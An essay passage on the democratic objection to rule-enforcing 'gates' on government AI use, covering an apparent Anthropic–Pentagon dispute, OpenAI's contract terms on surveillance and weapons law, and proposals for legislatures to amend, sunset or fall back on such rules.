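The other objection comes from democratic theory. Voters can remove a government but not the engineers who wrote a gate's rules, so a gate that elected officials can't change might let its designers rule indirectly. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize veto power over military operations and called its leaders "unelected tech executives". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more practically that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

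Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. A government that can change suppliers isn't controlled by any one of them, but changing takes time. Hegseth allowed up to six months, and Scientific American notes that the Pentagon has to remove each integration with existing software. Buying from several developers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for military AI, would weaken both a leader's control over a single system and a developer's power over the government.

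OpenAI's agreement raises the entrenchment problem in a different form. The company says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so its models must still meet those standards if the law changes. That protects citizens if a later government weakens the law, but it could also prevent an elected legislature from permitting something it had openly debated and approved. The published text supports OpenAI's reading most clearly for one weapons directive, which it cites by date. Other clauses refer only to "applicable law", which could include later changes. The restriction lasts only as long as the contract, which the government can end.

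A gate built into a state's own systems would be harder to escape, so its rules need a democratic way to change. The legislature could amend them by public vote, with a fixed delay before changes take effect to give courts and voters time to respond. The rules could also expire every few years unless the legislature renewed them. If expiry removed all protection, a leader would be tempted to block the renewal, so it would be safer for the gate to revert to a simple earlier rule, such as requiring approval from both a court and the department.

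Elected officials would then control the gate's rules collectively, and none of them could change the rules by private order. A leader with a loyal majority in the legislature could still repeal them like any other law. The legislature would also depend on administrators to install new rules, so someone outside the leader's control should check that the software matches the law.
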